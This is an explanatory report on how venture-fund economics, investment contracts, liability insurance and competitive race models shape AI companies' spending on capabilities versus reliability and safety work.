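# How venture financing shapes which AI capabilities and safety work get built

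## What does venture capital reward, and what is meant by safety work?

Venture capital is money that specialised funds invest in young companies in exchange for part ownership. The funds expect many of these companies to fail and rely on a few very large successes to make up for the losses. Venture investors helped finance much of the AI industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The question is whether this way of making money pushes AI companies to build more powerful systems faster and do less to make them dependable and safe. The answer depends on how a fund earns its profit and on what counts as safety, since AI companies use the word for several kinds of work.

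### How a venture fund works

A venture fund is a pool of money with a planned life of about ten years. Most of the money comes from limited partners, which are institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, but the fund's managers choose the companies to invest in. The managers charge a yearly management fee whatever the results and keep a share of any profit, called carried interest. Among funds that use Carta's software, the median fee is 2 percent while a fund is investing and the median carried interest is 20 percent, according to Carta's *Fund Economics Report 2025*. On those terms, the managers of a $100 million fund receive $2 million a year in fees during that period and $20 million for every $100 million of profit.

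Venture funds can take longer than their planned ten years to return money to investors. *US Private Equity & Venture Capital Benchmark Commentary* (Sample, Carneal and Slotsky, 2026) reports that 92 percent of the cash US venture funds paid out in 2025 came from funds started in 2007 or between 2011 and 2022, with the 2014 funds paying the most. Over the 25 years to the end of 2025, venture funds earned their investors 8.1 percent a year after fees, while the same payments into the Nasdaq stock index would have earned 11.7 percent. In the last year of that period, both earned about 21 percent.

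A fund gets its cash when a company has an exit, meaning a sale or a stock-market listing. Until then, its rights depend on the contract it signed when it invested. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a law review article by Weiss, describes the usual terms. Founders and employees hold common stock, while investors hold preferred stock with a liquidation preference, which is the right to receive a fixed sum, typically the amount they invested, before common shareholders receive anything.

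Suppose a fund pays $5 million for 20 percent of a company. If the company later sells for $10 million, a fifth of the price is only $2 million, so the fund uses its preference and takes its $5 million. If the company sells for $3 million, the fund takes all of it and the founders get nothing. Above a price of $25 million the 20 percent stake is worth more than the preference, and the fund converts its preferred stock into common stock. From there its gain has no ceiling: a sale at $1.15 billion would bring it $230 million. (Later investors usually dilute the 20 percent and bring preferences of their own, which complicates the sums but leaves their shape alone.)

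Investors also get a say in running the company. The lead investor in each major funding round usually takes a board seat, and investors often hold vetoes over large decisions, such as whether to accept a new investor. By the later stages, investors may control a majority of the board.

Staged financing may be venture investors' strongest means of influencing a company. A fund usually pays for a year or two of work, then reviews the company's progress before deciding whether to pay for more. A young company running out of cash can't easily refuse its investors' conditions, which could include a product launch date. It can look for money elsewhere, but as Weiss points out, other investors will wonder why the existing ones declined.

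Staging also exists for a good reason. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) gives a small example. A project costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000. On average it loses $10, so nobody should fund it. Now suppose a test comes out well one time in ten, and that after a good result the project's chance of success is 10 percent. A project that passes is worth $890 on average after paying the $110. Since only one in ten passes, the test is worth running at any price below $89. The overall chance of success is still 1 percent, but the investor can stop before spending the $110 in the nine cases out of ten where the test goes badly.

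But the investor has to be able to see the result of the test. A company can easily show rising sales or a model's better exam score at the next funding round, but it is much harder to show an accident that did not happen.

### Power-law returns

Take a $100 million fund that puts $5 million into each of 20 companies, and leave the management fee aside.

| Companies | Invested | Returned |
|---|---|---|
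| 12 failures | $60 million | $0 |
| 7 modest successes | $35 million | $70 million |
| 1 very large success | $5 million | $230 million |
| All 20 | $100 million | $300 million |

The fund triples its $100 million, making a profit of $200 million, of which the managers keep $40 million as carried interest. More than three quarters of the cash comes from one company, which returns 46 times its cost. If that company had also failed, the fund would have returned $70 million and the managers would have earned no carried interest.

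The managers' incentives are just as lopsided. Rescuing one of the failures so that it pays back its $5 million raises their carried interest by $1 million, while making the big success 10 percent bigger raises it by $4.6 million.

Venture returns come largely from a small share of investments. Kerr and colleagues examined US startups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55 percent ended at a loss. Only 6 percent returned more than five times the investment, and those produced about half of all the money returned. The economists had to estimate many missing exit values, but they got similar results under a wide range of assumptions. Andreessen Horowitz's *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital* used records from Horsley Bridge, a limited partner in hundreds of funds. It found that about 6 percent of investments generated about 60 percent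 of returns, a slightly higher concentration.

Other datasets give different failure rates. Levine (2019), in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*, reports that almost two thirds of financings in the preceding decade lost money and fewer than 4 percent returned ten times their cost. Kyle Stanford (2025), an analyst at the data company PitchBook, says in *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* that around 80 percent of investments return no more than they cost and fewer than 5 percent return 20 times their cost or more. Stanford adds that these figures come from a fairly diversified market and would probably shift in a concentrated one. The present market is concentrated. PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report* estimates that ten companies hold 51.8 percent of the value of all US unicorns (private companies worth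 at least $1 billion).

The example is generous in assuming that the fund triples its money. For funds started in 2017, Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* reports a median return of 1.89 times the money paid in, counting stakes not yet sold, and a cutoff of 4.08 times for the top tenth. Walker, in *What Top 10 Percent VC Fund Performance Actually Looks Like*, estimates that only the top 10 to 15 percent of funds more than triple their money.

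Investors call the pattern a power law, after a family of curves in which very large values are rare but much less rare than in a bell curve. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) fits such a curve to several of these datasets. In the fitted curve, the share of investments that return more than *x* times their cost is (*x*/0.35)^−1.05. About 33 percent of investments would therefore return more than their cost, 6 percent more than five times their cost and 3 percent more than ten times, close to the historical figures. The curve fits failures poorly because its minimum return is 35 percent of cost, while most real failures return nothing.

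The formula also has no upper limit on returns, and the average depends heavily on where a limit is set. If every return above 50 times cost counts as exactly 50, the average investment returns about 1.9 times its cost. If the limit is 1,000 instead, the average rises to about 2.6, even though only about one investment in 180 returns more than 50 times its cost.

Venture investors apparently cannot recognise the winners early. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one successful venture firm gave each company when they first invested. The correlation between score and eventual return was 0.1, so the scores were close to useless as predictions. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) compared the portfolios of 8,249 investors with random ones drawn from the same years, industries and regions. The real portfolios were no more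 likely to contain very large successes. However, the study lacked company valuations, so it measured success roughly, by the size of a company's next funding round relative to the current one.

An investor who cannot predict which company will be the winner can still avoid companies that have no chance of becoming it. In the example fund, the 19 companies other than the winner returned an average of $3.7 million on each $5 million investment. So a company with the usual risk of failure and no prospect of enormous growth loses the fund money on average, even though it might become a good business.

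Scott Shane, a professor of entrepreneurship who also manages a venture fund, argues in CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026) that investors gain more by avoiding failures and paying lower prices than by pursuing the biggest successes. Shane's model portfolio has 100 investments of $1 million: 60 return nothing, 25 return 1.8 times their cost, ten return 5 times, four return 18 times and one returns 50 times. A 10 percent better chance of finding the 50-times company adds only about 2 percent to the total, while Shane estimates that a 10 percent improvement in avoiding losses adds roughly 10 to 12 percent after tax.

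The arithmetic is weaker than the argument. The listed returns add up to $217 million, not the $260 million given in the article. Turning six of the 60 failures into 1.8-times companies would add $10.8 million, or 5 percent before tax. If "big success" includes the four 18-times companies, a 10 percent improvement there would add slightly more, $12.2 million. In the $100 million example fund, where one company matters far more, a 10 percent better chance of the big success is worth $23 million, compared with $12 million for turning a tenth of the failures into modest successes. But Shane is right that failures cost a fund money. Power-law returns give investors a strong reason to want enormous growth, but do not make them indifferent to whether a product works.

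### Capability, reliability and safety work

An AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on its own, can illustrate capability, reliability and safety work. Capability work enables a system to do more or to do it better, such as training the agent to finish a job that would take an engineer a day when it could previously finish only hour-long jobs. Reliability work makes a system perform its intended task consistently, such as getting the agent to complete the same routine update correctly 99 times in 100 instead of 90. Customers notice this improvement and will pay for it. Safety work lowers the chance or the size of harm, including harm to people who are not customers. It includes checking whether a criminal could use the agent to break into a hospital's computers, and training the agent to refuse.

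Some writers use "AI safety" more narrowly. Weiss reserves it mainly for future catastrophes, such as advanced systems escaping human control, and puts present harms, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, under "AI ethics". For investors' incentives, who suffers a harm matters more than when it occurs, so safety work here includes work on both present and future harms.

Capability work and safety work overlap. After its first round of training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, so it might answer a customer's complaint with another complaint. Developers fix this by training the model on examples of requests with good answers. They also ask people to compare pairs of its answers, then train it towards the preferred ones. This makes the model far easier to sell, because it now does what users ask. It also makes the model safer, because it can follow an instruction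 to stop or to stay out of certain files. But the same training makes it more useful to criminals. A company's total for "safety spending" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the work was and whom it protected.

A company's incentive to pay for safety work depends heavily on who would be harmed. Suppose $10 million of extra testing on the coding agent would prevent $30 million of damage to customers' own systems. The company has a selfish reason to pay, because customers who suffer the damage will cancel, sue or demand a lower price. If the same testing would instead prevent $30 million of damage to strangers whose systems the agent's users attack, society benefits just as much, but the company spends $10 million and gets nothing back. Economists call the damage to strangers an externality, or external harm. The company counts it only if something forces it to, such as a lawsuit,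 a regulator, an insurer or bad publicity. People who use a product for free fall somewhere in between, since they can leave but take little revenue with them.

Investors' willingness to fund reliability is weak evidence that they will fund protection for outsiders, because customers pay for reliability but usually not for protecting other people. Family firms and listed companies would also be tempted to ignore outsiders' losses, so blaming venture capital in particular requires showing that companies with venture money ignore external harm more than they would under other owners.

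Making companies pay for the damage they cause would narrow the gap but not close it. A court cannot collect more than a company and its insurers have, so no liability law could make a company pay for most of the harm in the catastrophes that Weiss describes.

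## When does an investor gain from a faster and riskier launch?

An investor's view of a risky launch depends partly on how the investor shares in gains and losses and on who pays if the product hurts people. The following example examines these factors separately, using a hypothetical company with no rivals that could overtake it while it tests its product. The company can follow a careful plan or a fast one. All sums are in millions of dollars.

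### Sharing the gains but not the losses

A fund invests 100 of its limited partners' money and owns the whole company. The careful plan has a 60 percent chance of an exit at 200, and the fast plan has a 5 percent chance of an exit at 2,000. If either plan fails, the company is worth nothing. The careful plan is worth 120 on average and the fast plan 100, so an owner who cared only about the average would choose the careful plan.

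The fund's manager keeps 20 percent of any gain. The careful plan has a 60 percent chance of gaining 100, which would give the manager 20, so the manager's expected share is 12. The fast plan has a 5 percent chance of gaining 1,900, which would give the manager 380, so the expected share is 19. The manager therefore prefers the fast plan, even though it is worth less overall. That choice reduces the limited partners' expected proceeds from 108 to 81.

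*Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) compares carried interest to an option, a contract that pays its holder if a price rises and costs nothing more if it falls. An option becomes more valuable as the possible outcomes spread further apart, even if their average stays the same.

However, funds usually calculate carried interest on the profit of the whole fund, after subtracting losses. Suppose the fund's other investments have already made a large profit. If this company fails, the fund's profit falls by 100 and the manager loses 20. The manager can expect 4 from the careful plan (20 percent of the average gain of 20) and nothing from the fast plan, so the manager prefers the careful plan, as the limited partners do.

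Without such a cushion, the result depends on how many companies the fund holds. In a fund of 20 companies like this one, whose results are independent, the manager can expect about 7.2 per company if they all follow the fast plan and 4.4 if they all follow the careful one. With 100 companies, the figures are 3.4 and 4.0, so the manager prefers the careful plan. Netting losses across the fund weakens the manager's incentive to choose the fast plan but doesn't always remove it. Netting probably helps less in a fund that holds mostly AI companies, because a slump in AI would hurt them all.

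A fund should be most tempted to gamble when it is short of the profit it needs. Broughman and Wansley describe a lawsuit over Good Technology, a startup that made security software for mobile devices. In March 2015 the company received an $825 million offer, which its board dismissed because it expected a stock-market listing at $1 billion or more. Poor quarterly results then forced the board to postpone the listing. One investor on the board urged an immediate sale, but a director from the venture firm Oak Investment Partners refused to sell for less than $1.5 billion. That September BlackBerry bought the company for $425 million. The venture investors had the right to be paid first, so common shareholders received only $40 million.

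Some of those shareholders sued, arguing that the venture directors had held out for a price that would earn them carried interest. The judge saw evidence that the directors' financial interests had made them too willing to take risks. The parties settled for $52 million before trial, so no court decided whether the claim was true.

### When outsiders bear the harm

Carried interest exists only in investment funds, but other owners can also gain from a dangerous launch. If the fast plan's chance of success rose to 10 percent, the plan would be worth 200 on average. Suppose it also had a 5 percent chance of doing 3,000 of harm to outsiders, whether or not the company succeeded, for an expected harm of 150. Any shareholder who ignored that harm would prefer the fast plan, worth 200, to the careful one, worth 120. Society would gain only 50 from the fast plan and would be better off with the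 careful one.

Giving accident victims a right to sue changes the fast plan's value to shareholders only slightly. Shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. Victims collect nothing if the company has failed by the time of the accident, and at most 2,000 if it has succeeded. The chance of both a success and an accident is 0.5 percent, so the expected payment is 10 and the fast plan is still worth 190 to shareholders.

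Compulsory insurance works much better in the example. A fair premium equals the expected payout, which is 150 for the fast plan and nothing for the careful one. Once the company has to pay the premium, the fast plan is worth 50, so shareholders choose the careful plan.

| Average value | Careful plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| To shareholders, with no liability | 120 | 200 |
| To shareholders, with liability limited to the company's assets | 120 | 190 |
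| To shareholders, with compulsory insurance at a fair price | 120 | 50 |
| To society | 120 | 50 |

A large company with plenty of other assets would not need the insurance. If it launched the product itself, victims could collect the full 3,000, and the fast plan would be worth 50 to its shareholders too. So the problem here is that young companies have too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause, whoever finances them.

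Insurance also doesn't solve the carried-interest problem. A manager paid on this one investment would need to raise 250 from the limited partners to cover 100 for the company and 150 for the premium. Success would bring a gain of 1,750 and carried interest of 350. At a 10 percent chance of success, that carried interest has an expected value of 35, well above the 12 from the careful plan. The limited partners could expect only 165 back on their 250, so they ought to refuse if they understood the risks.

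Investors have their own reason to fear an accident, since it could destroy the company and their stake with it, but in the example this fear has little effect. If every accident wiped out the company, shareholders would lose an expected 10 (5 percent of 200), which again leaves the fast plan at 190. They would switch to the careful plan only if the chance of an accident were above 40 percent, whereas society would want them to switch at anything above 2.5 percent. Fear of losing their stake should therefore discourage launches that will probably end badly, but do much less to discourage those with a small chance of disaster.

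An accident could also hurt an investor's reputation and other investments. Those extra losses would have to exceed 1,400 to change the choice in the example. A small fund doesn't have that much to lose, but a pension fund with large holdings across the AI industry might, especially if an accident led governments to restrict every company's products.

### AI liability insurance in 2026

The insurance in the example covers the whole 3,000 at a premium that reflects the danger. AI companies could not buy anything like it in 2026.

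Most US businesses have had some AI cover by default because insurers wrote their standard policies before generative AI spread. Insurers are now removing that cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year, and cites reporting by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests. By November the exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

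Specialist policies fill some of the gap. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool that screens mortgages, and startups such as Armilla AI and Testudo offer dedicated policies. But CSIS estimates that one customer can buy at most $25 million to $50 million of cover. Few customers seem to have bought these policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply insurers with evidence about AI risks, says most companies have no AI-specific policy (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

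The companies that train the largest models have more insurance, but not nearly enough to cover a disaster. OpenAI is reportedly covered for up to roughly $300 million. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic also warns investors, in the filing for its planned stock-market listing, that no single insurer may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

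An insurance policy with a low limit would not change the choice in the example. If the law required cover of 300, the fair premium would be 15. Victims could still pursue the company for the rest of their losses, which would cost shareholders another 10 on average, so the fast plan would be worth 175. Shareholders would prefer the careful plan only if the policy covered at least about 1,450.

The price of insurance matters as much as the coverage limit. If an insurer could not tell the careful plan from the fast one and charged 75 for either, the fast plan would come out ahead, 125 to 45. Insurers do have trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, which found that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability. Insurers cannot tell how large the largest loss could be, they lack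 data on how often losses occur, and they cannot see which models their customers run or how well they control them. One faulty model could also produce thousands of claims at once.

Insurers have overcome problems like these before. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and almost every other state followed. Car insurers later funded crash tests that helped shape vehicle design. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, insurers worried about cyberattacks in the 2010s helped make it normal to ask users for more than a password, a precaution called multi-factor authentication. But CSIS notes that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' security.

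Some startups are trying to solve the verification problem for AI. Harbor, which raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to monitor a company's AI agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This could protect businesses that use AI, but it is much more limited than insuring a developer against a catastrophe.

CSIS proposes a federal backstop for the largest losses, like the Price-Anderson Act, the US law that combines private insurance for nuclear accidents with a second layer funded by the industry. An AI backstop would make victims more likely to receive compensation. But if developers paid less than the fair price for it, taxpayers would carry part of the risk and the fast plan would regain some of its advantage.

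### What a company can show before the next round

So far we have assumed that the investor picks the plan. In practice, founders make most of the decisions, and investors influence those decisions by choosing what to reward. According to Broughman and Wansley, investors and founders agree at each funding round on milestones for the company to reach before the next one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out the standard economic model of how such rewards can go wrong when workers have several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. In a simple version, a worker is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and will divide the time between two tasks as the employer asks. If the employer then offers a bonus for the task it can measure, the worker moves all 40 hours to that task, because only time spent on it earns extra money. An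 employer that badly needs some of both tasks does better to pay a fixed wage and no bonus, even though it can measure one task perfectly.

In less extreme cases, a smaller bonus makes sense. For a worker who does not mind risk, the best bonus for an extra hour of measured work is the value of that hour minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the hour is worth $100 and displaces half an hour of unmeasured work worth $160 an hour, the best bonus is $20. If it displaces a full hour, the employer should pay no bonus.

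The next funding round is a very large bonus. A founder with three months left before it might have to choose between adding a feature that raises the chance of getting the money from 60 to 70 percent and running tests that cut the chance of the 3,000 accident from 5 to 1 percent. The tests would prevent 120 of expected harm. But new investors can try the feature, while they may struggle to distinguish thorough testing from a confident presentation about it, so a founder who needs the money will probably build the feature.

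Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits venture investors only partly, because the employer in it values both tasks. Venture investors do value some work that is hard to see, such as secure code that will save the company trouble in three years, and for that work the model explains why milestones can hurt the investors who set them. But an investor who loses nothing when people outside the company are harmed has little reason to reward work that protects them, even if that work is easy to measure.

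Better measurement can still help when a customer, insurer or regulator wants the result. An outside laboratory could test models and give investors scores to compare. Each company would then have a reason to improve its score, and perhaps to neglect dangers the test doesn't cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis also supports putting tasks that are hard to measure into separate jobs with weaker bonuses. An AI company could give its safety researchers fixed pay and forbid a launch until they have finished certain tests, though it would still need the next funding round to pay their salaries.

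Staging can also make a launch safer, because investors can stop funding a project when early trials go badly. This protects outsiders if the danger appears during the trials and investors expect it to hurt the business. Staging is much less useful against an accident with a 5 percent chance of ever happening, because a short trial will most likely go well.

### Do investors push founders to take more risk?

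Investors' appetite for risk matters most if founders would otherwise be more careful. Broughman and Wansley argue that founders are more cautious than venture investors. Founders often have most of their wealth and several years of their career in one company. A fund spreads its money over many companies, and its limited partners spread theirs further still, so a single failure hurts the founder far more. Much of the older research assumed roughly the opposite, that founders might take excessive risks or waste the money and that venture investors supervised them.

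Their worked example shows how an ordinary investment contract can overcome a founder's caution. A startup needs $20 million, and each of its two plans has four equally likely outcomes. The low-risk plan leads to a sale at $12 million, $20 million, $25 million or $75 million, an average of $33 million. The high-risk plan leads to a sale at $50 million in one case, $150 million in another and nothing in the other two, an average of $50 million. The founder is risk-averse because, in the model, the benefit of money rises with its square root, so a payout four times as large is only twice as good.

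If the investors hold common stock, the founder prefers the low-risk plan. If they instead hold participating preferred stock, they first get their $20 million back and then also receive a share of the rest. A sale at $12 million or $20 million then leaves the founder with nothing, just as a failure would. The low-risk plan loses most of its benefit to the founder, who switches to the high-risk plan. Convertible preferred stock, which is more common, pays either the preference or a share of the sale price. Its effect is less regular and can even reverse around the price at which investors convert.

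The contract makes the founder's income less certain, so investors offer something in return, such as the chance to sell some shares early, job security after a bad year, or a respectable exit if the company fails. In the example, being able to sell $2 million of shares when the company is doing well raises the deal's value to the founder from $14.7 million to $17.2 million. This costs the investors nothing on average because they pay a fair price for the shares.

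This high-risk plan is worth $17 million more than the low-risk one, so the investors are not pushing the founder into a bad bet. The bargain would be hard to object to if all the losses fell on the people who agreed to it. Broughman and Wansley worry that other people bear some of the losses. Some harms appear only after the investors have sold their shares, and others fall on outsiders because the company has no money left to compensate them.

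Financial risk becomes dangerous to outsiders when a company saves time by skipping precautions. The professors point to "blitzscaling", a strategy of putting speed ahead of efficiency that the venture investor Reid Hoffman has promoted. Hoffman advises founders to vet new employees less carefully, release products that embarrass them and ignore problems that do not yet threaten the company. A company in a hurry might also spend less on security. But Hoffman also says that founders should not release anything that would leave them ashamed or facing criminal charges, and that synthetic biology needs tighter risk management.

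Zenefits, an insurance startup, offers a rare example of a named investor pushing a company to grow faster. Its chief executive planned to hire 20 sales representatives by the end of 2014. The Andreessen Horowitz partner on its board said the target should be five times higher. Zenefits also let employees sell insurance without licences until regulators in Washington state began investigating. The article gives no evidence that the investor asked for unlicensed selling.

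Most advice from investors is private, and nobody can observe what the same company would have done without it. Broughman and Wansley therefore rely on public statements and prominent cases, which overrepresent scandals. They also show that investors have become more lenient. In a study from the mid-1990s, 40 percent of founder-CEOs lost that job within 40 months. Among companies that first raised venture money between 2004 and 2014, about 15 percent had replaced the founder with an outsider within four years. This fits their theory, but competition among funds for popular founders would also make investors more lenient, and they accept that it is part of the explanation.

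Their account also weakens the argument that concern for reputation will make investors careful. Venture investors need future founders to want their money, so they rarely sue founders or criticise them in public. A reputation for tolerance helps a fund win deals, and wanting to keep that reputation could make the fund slower to stop a founder who is endangering other people.

But a willingness to take financial risk can favour safety. Weiss argues that investors with a cap on their profits have less reason to give up value today for possible later gains, a sacrifice that strict safety standards may require. An investor hoping for an enormous exit in ten years might pay for precautions that a more cautious investor would consider too expensive, if an accident before then would ruin the exit.

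## Does a race for one large market reduce spending on safety?

The company in the launch example had no rivals, so the only drawback of a careful plan was delay. Most AI companies do have rivals, and one that spends three extra months on testing may lose its customers to a competitor. Economists have modeled this problem in several ways and reached different conclusions about whether competition makes companies less careful, largely because they made different assumptions about who pays for accidents.

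### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

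A team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what the paper calls enmity. In a commercial race, *e* could stand for the share of the prize that the losers miss. At *e* = 1 they get nothing, as in a winner-take-all market, and at *e* = 0.5 they get half as much as the winner.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* both equal 1, and neither team knows its own ability or the other's. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. If both teams start at a safety level of 0.8, winning instead of losing is worth 0.8, so the cut brings an expected gain of 0.008. It also raises the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting until their safety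 level reaches 0.5, where the gain equals the loss and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

With five teams, each expects to win only one time in five, so the same cut lowers its expected payoff by 0.002. The teams keep cutting until safety reaches 0.2, where the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With *n* teams, the safety level is µ/(*en*), capped at 1. Halving *e*, the amount the losers miss, therefore has the same effect as halving the number of teams. If the losers get half as much as the winner, the chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to zero with two teams, and from 80 to 60 percent with five.

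This race becomes more dangerous when each team learns its own ability, because weak teams take risks to catch up. When *e* and µ are both 1, the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. The figures are the same if teams also know each other's abilities.

Adding teams can lower the risk. If ability affects a team's chance of winning much more than skimping on safety does, and each team knows only its own ability, only weak teams skimp, and a weak team seldom beats four others. With *e* at 0.5 and µ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent.

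Teams in this model have no budgets, so it can't show what happens when investors give them more money.

### What more money does

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds limited budgets to a model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of finishing first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe but slows the firm down. The first firm to build AGI stands to gain a great deal, but a catastrophe caused by any firm hurts them all.

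The economists first considered a fixed pool of resources split among more firms. Each firm then puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI arrives sooner and, once it arrives, is more likely to end in catastrophe. The firms might all prefer a slower race, but none can easily slow down alone.

They also found a critical market size, measured in number of firms. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below that size. Above it, the risk is so high that the firm can expect a loss, yet it races anyway. UChicago Harris (2026) reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt the firm even if it had stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win.

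An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well and nothing to the losers, and a catastrophe costs every firm 200. At a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, winning is worth 70 on average. At a 40 percent risk it is worth −20, so each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival builds it at the same risk, the firm can expect −80, so a firm that believes someone will build AGI would still rather win.

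Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can lower the risk because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed. Once the number of firms exceeds the critical market size, extra resources raise the risk.

The effect of venture capital therefore depends on where the money goes. A billion dollars for an existing laboratory in a concentrated industry might lower the risk of catastrophe, although it would also leave society less time to prepare. If the same billion launched a new laboratory, it would add a competitor. The result about splitting a fixed pool doesn't quite cover that case, because the newcomer brings new money, but it suggests that the other firms would shift towards speed. Venture funds exist largely to finance newcomers, so if the model is right,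 they may do more harm by adding competitors than by pressing any one company to hurry.

In the model, a firm that can convincingly commit to more safety gives its rivals a reason to slow down too. A cautious, publicly funded project could have a similar effect. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is close to the opposite of what venture capital does.

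A race for a market is only one reason laboratories may develop AI too fast. Each may also ignore the danger its speed creates for others, which can happen even without a race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the two using a model in which each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the main calculation, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they jointly chose one pace to protect their combined interests, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1 percent chance of catastrophe.

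If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, more than 90 percent of that difference in risk disappears. If Gan first makes each laboratory count the danger to the others, the contest explains less of what remains. The contest explains an average of 65 percent of the difference across the two orders, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

These percentages depend on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan makes the contest just strong enough for racing laboratories to spend half their computing power on research. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, not how strong it is. The joint pace also leaves out losses to the public, so a pace that counted them could be slower still.

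Companies might also stop racing out of self-interest. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose profits would end permanently in a disaster. If another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 3 percent and carries a 2 percent chance of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is larger than the gain, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does. Both stop if each can see immediately that the other has stopped, but if they find out slowly enough, they may race until there is a disaster.

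That self-restraint works only for disasters that would ruin the companies themselves, not for accidents that mainly harm outsiders.

### When the buyers of a model pay for its accidents

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studied a different market and reached a more favourable view of competition. In this market, one company, the provider, sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to run customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or reputation, but the provider pays nothing.

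The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then bargains with each agency over the price of access. Each agency can then add its own safety training before the agencies decide how much to sell. Everyone tries to maximise profit. More training reduces accidents, but each additional example helps less than the one before.

Competition gives an agency an extra reason to pay for training, because fewer accidents lower its costs and let it take customers from the others. Taking those customers adds nothing to the industry's total profit, so the agencies generally aim for more safety than would maximise that total. Under Tsoy's formulas, if doubling the training halves the cost of accidents, five agencies selling moderately similar services would each aim for about 53 percent more safety training than the amount that maximises their combined profit.

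But adding competitors doesn't necessarily make every product safer. Each agency sells less when it has more competitors, so accidents cost it less in total. Under the same assumptions, each agency aims for about 17 percent less training when there are five agencies instead of two. The provider, however, has more reason to train the model as it gains customers, because one round of training improves the model for all of them. With enough customers, the provider may do so much training that the agencies stop paying for any themselves.

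The provider can still spend too little on safety, because it recovers only part of the benefit to the agencies through access fees. As a group, the agencies would sometimes pay for more safety work, but each one bargains separately, so they don't reach such a deal.

Tsoy used the model to compare ways for a government to raise safety spending. Suppose each agency wants the equivalent of 100 units of training. If the provider supplies 30, each agency adds 70. If an audit then forces the provider to supply 50, each agency adds only 50 and the chatbot is no safer, although sharing the training saves the industry money. The audit makes the chatbot safer only if it requires more than 100. A safety standard for the finished chatbot also improves safety only if it exceeds what the agencies would choose anyway. An overly strict rule could drive the provider out of the market or lead the agencies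 to give up on AI.

Fines encourage more training by making accidents more expensive, but they also reduce profits. Subsidies avoid that problem, but the public pays for them. They work best when they go to whoever is paying for the last unit of training, which is the agencies if they are buying any and the provider otherwise. The government could recover some of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit. All these results assume that regulators can measure safety and enforce the rules perfectly.

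The race to AGI and the market for chatbots produce different results because they differ in several ways at once:

| | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Who competes | Developers | Businesses that buy one developer's model |
| What success brings | A very large prize for arriving first | More sales |
| Who pays for an accident | Every firm, whichever one caused it | The business whose product failed |
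| Cost of safety work | Slower progress | Money |
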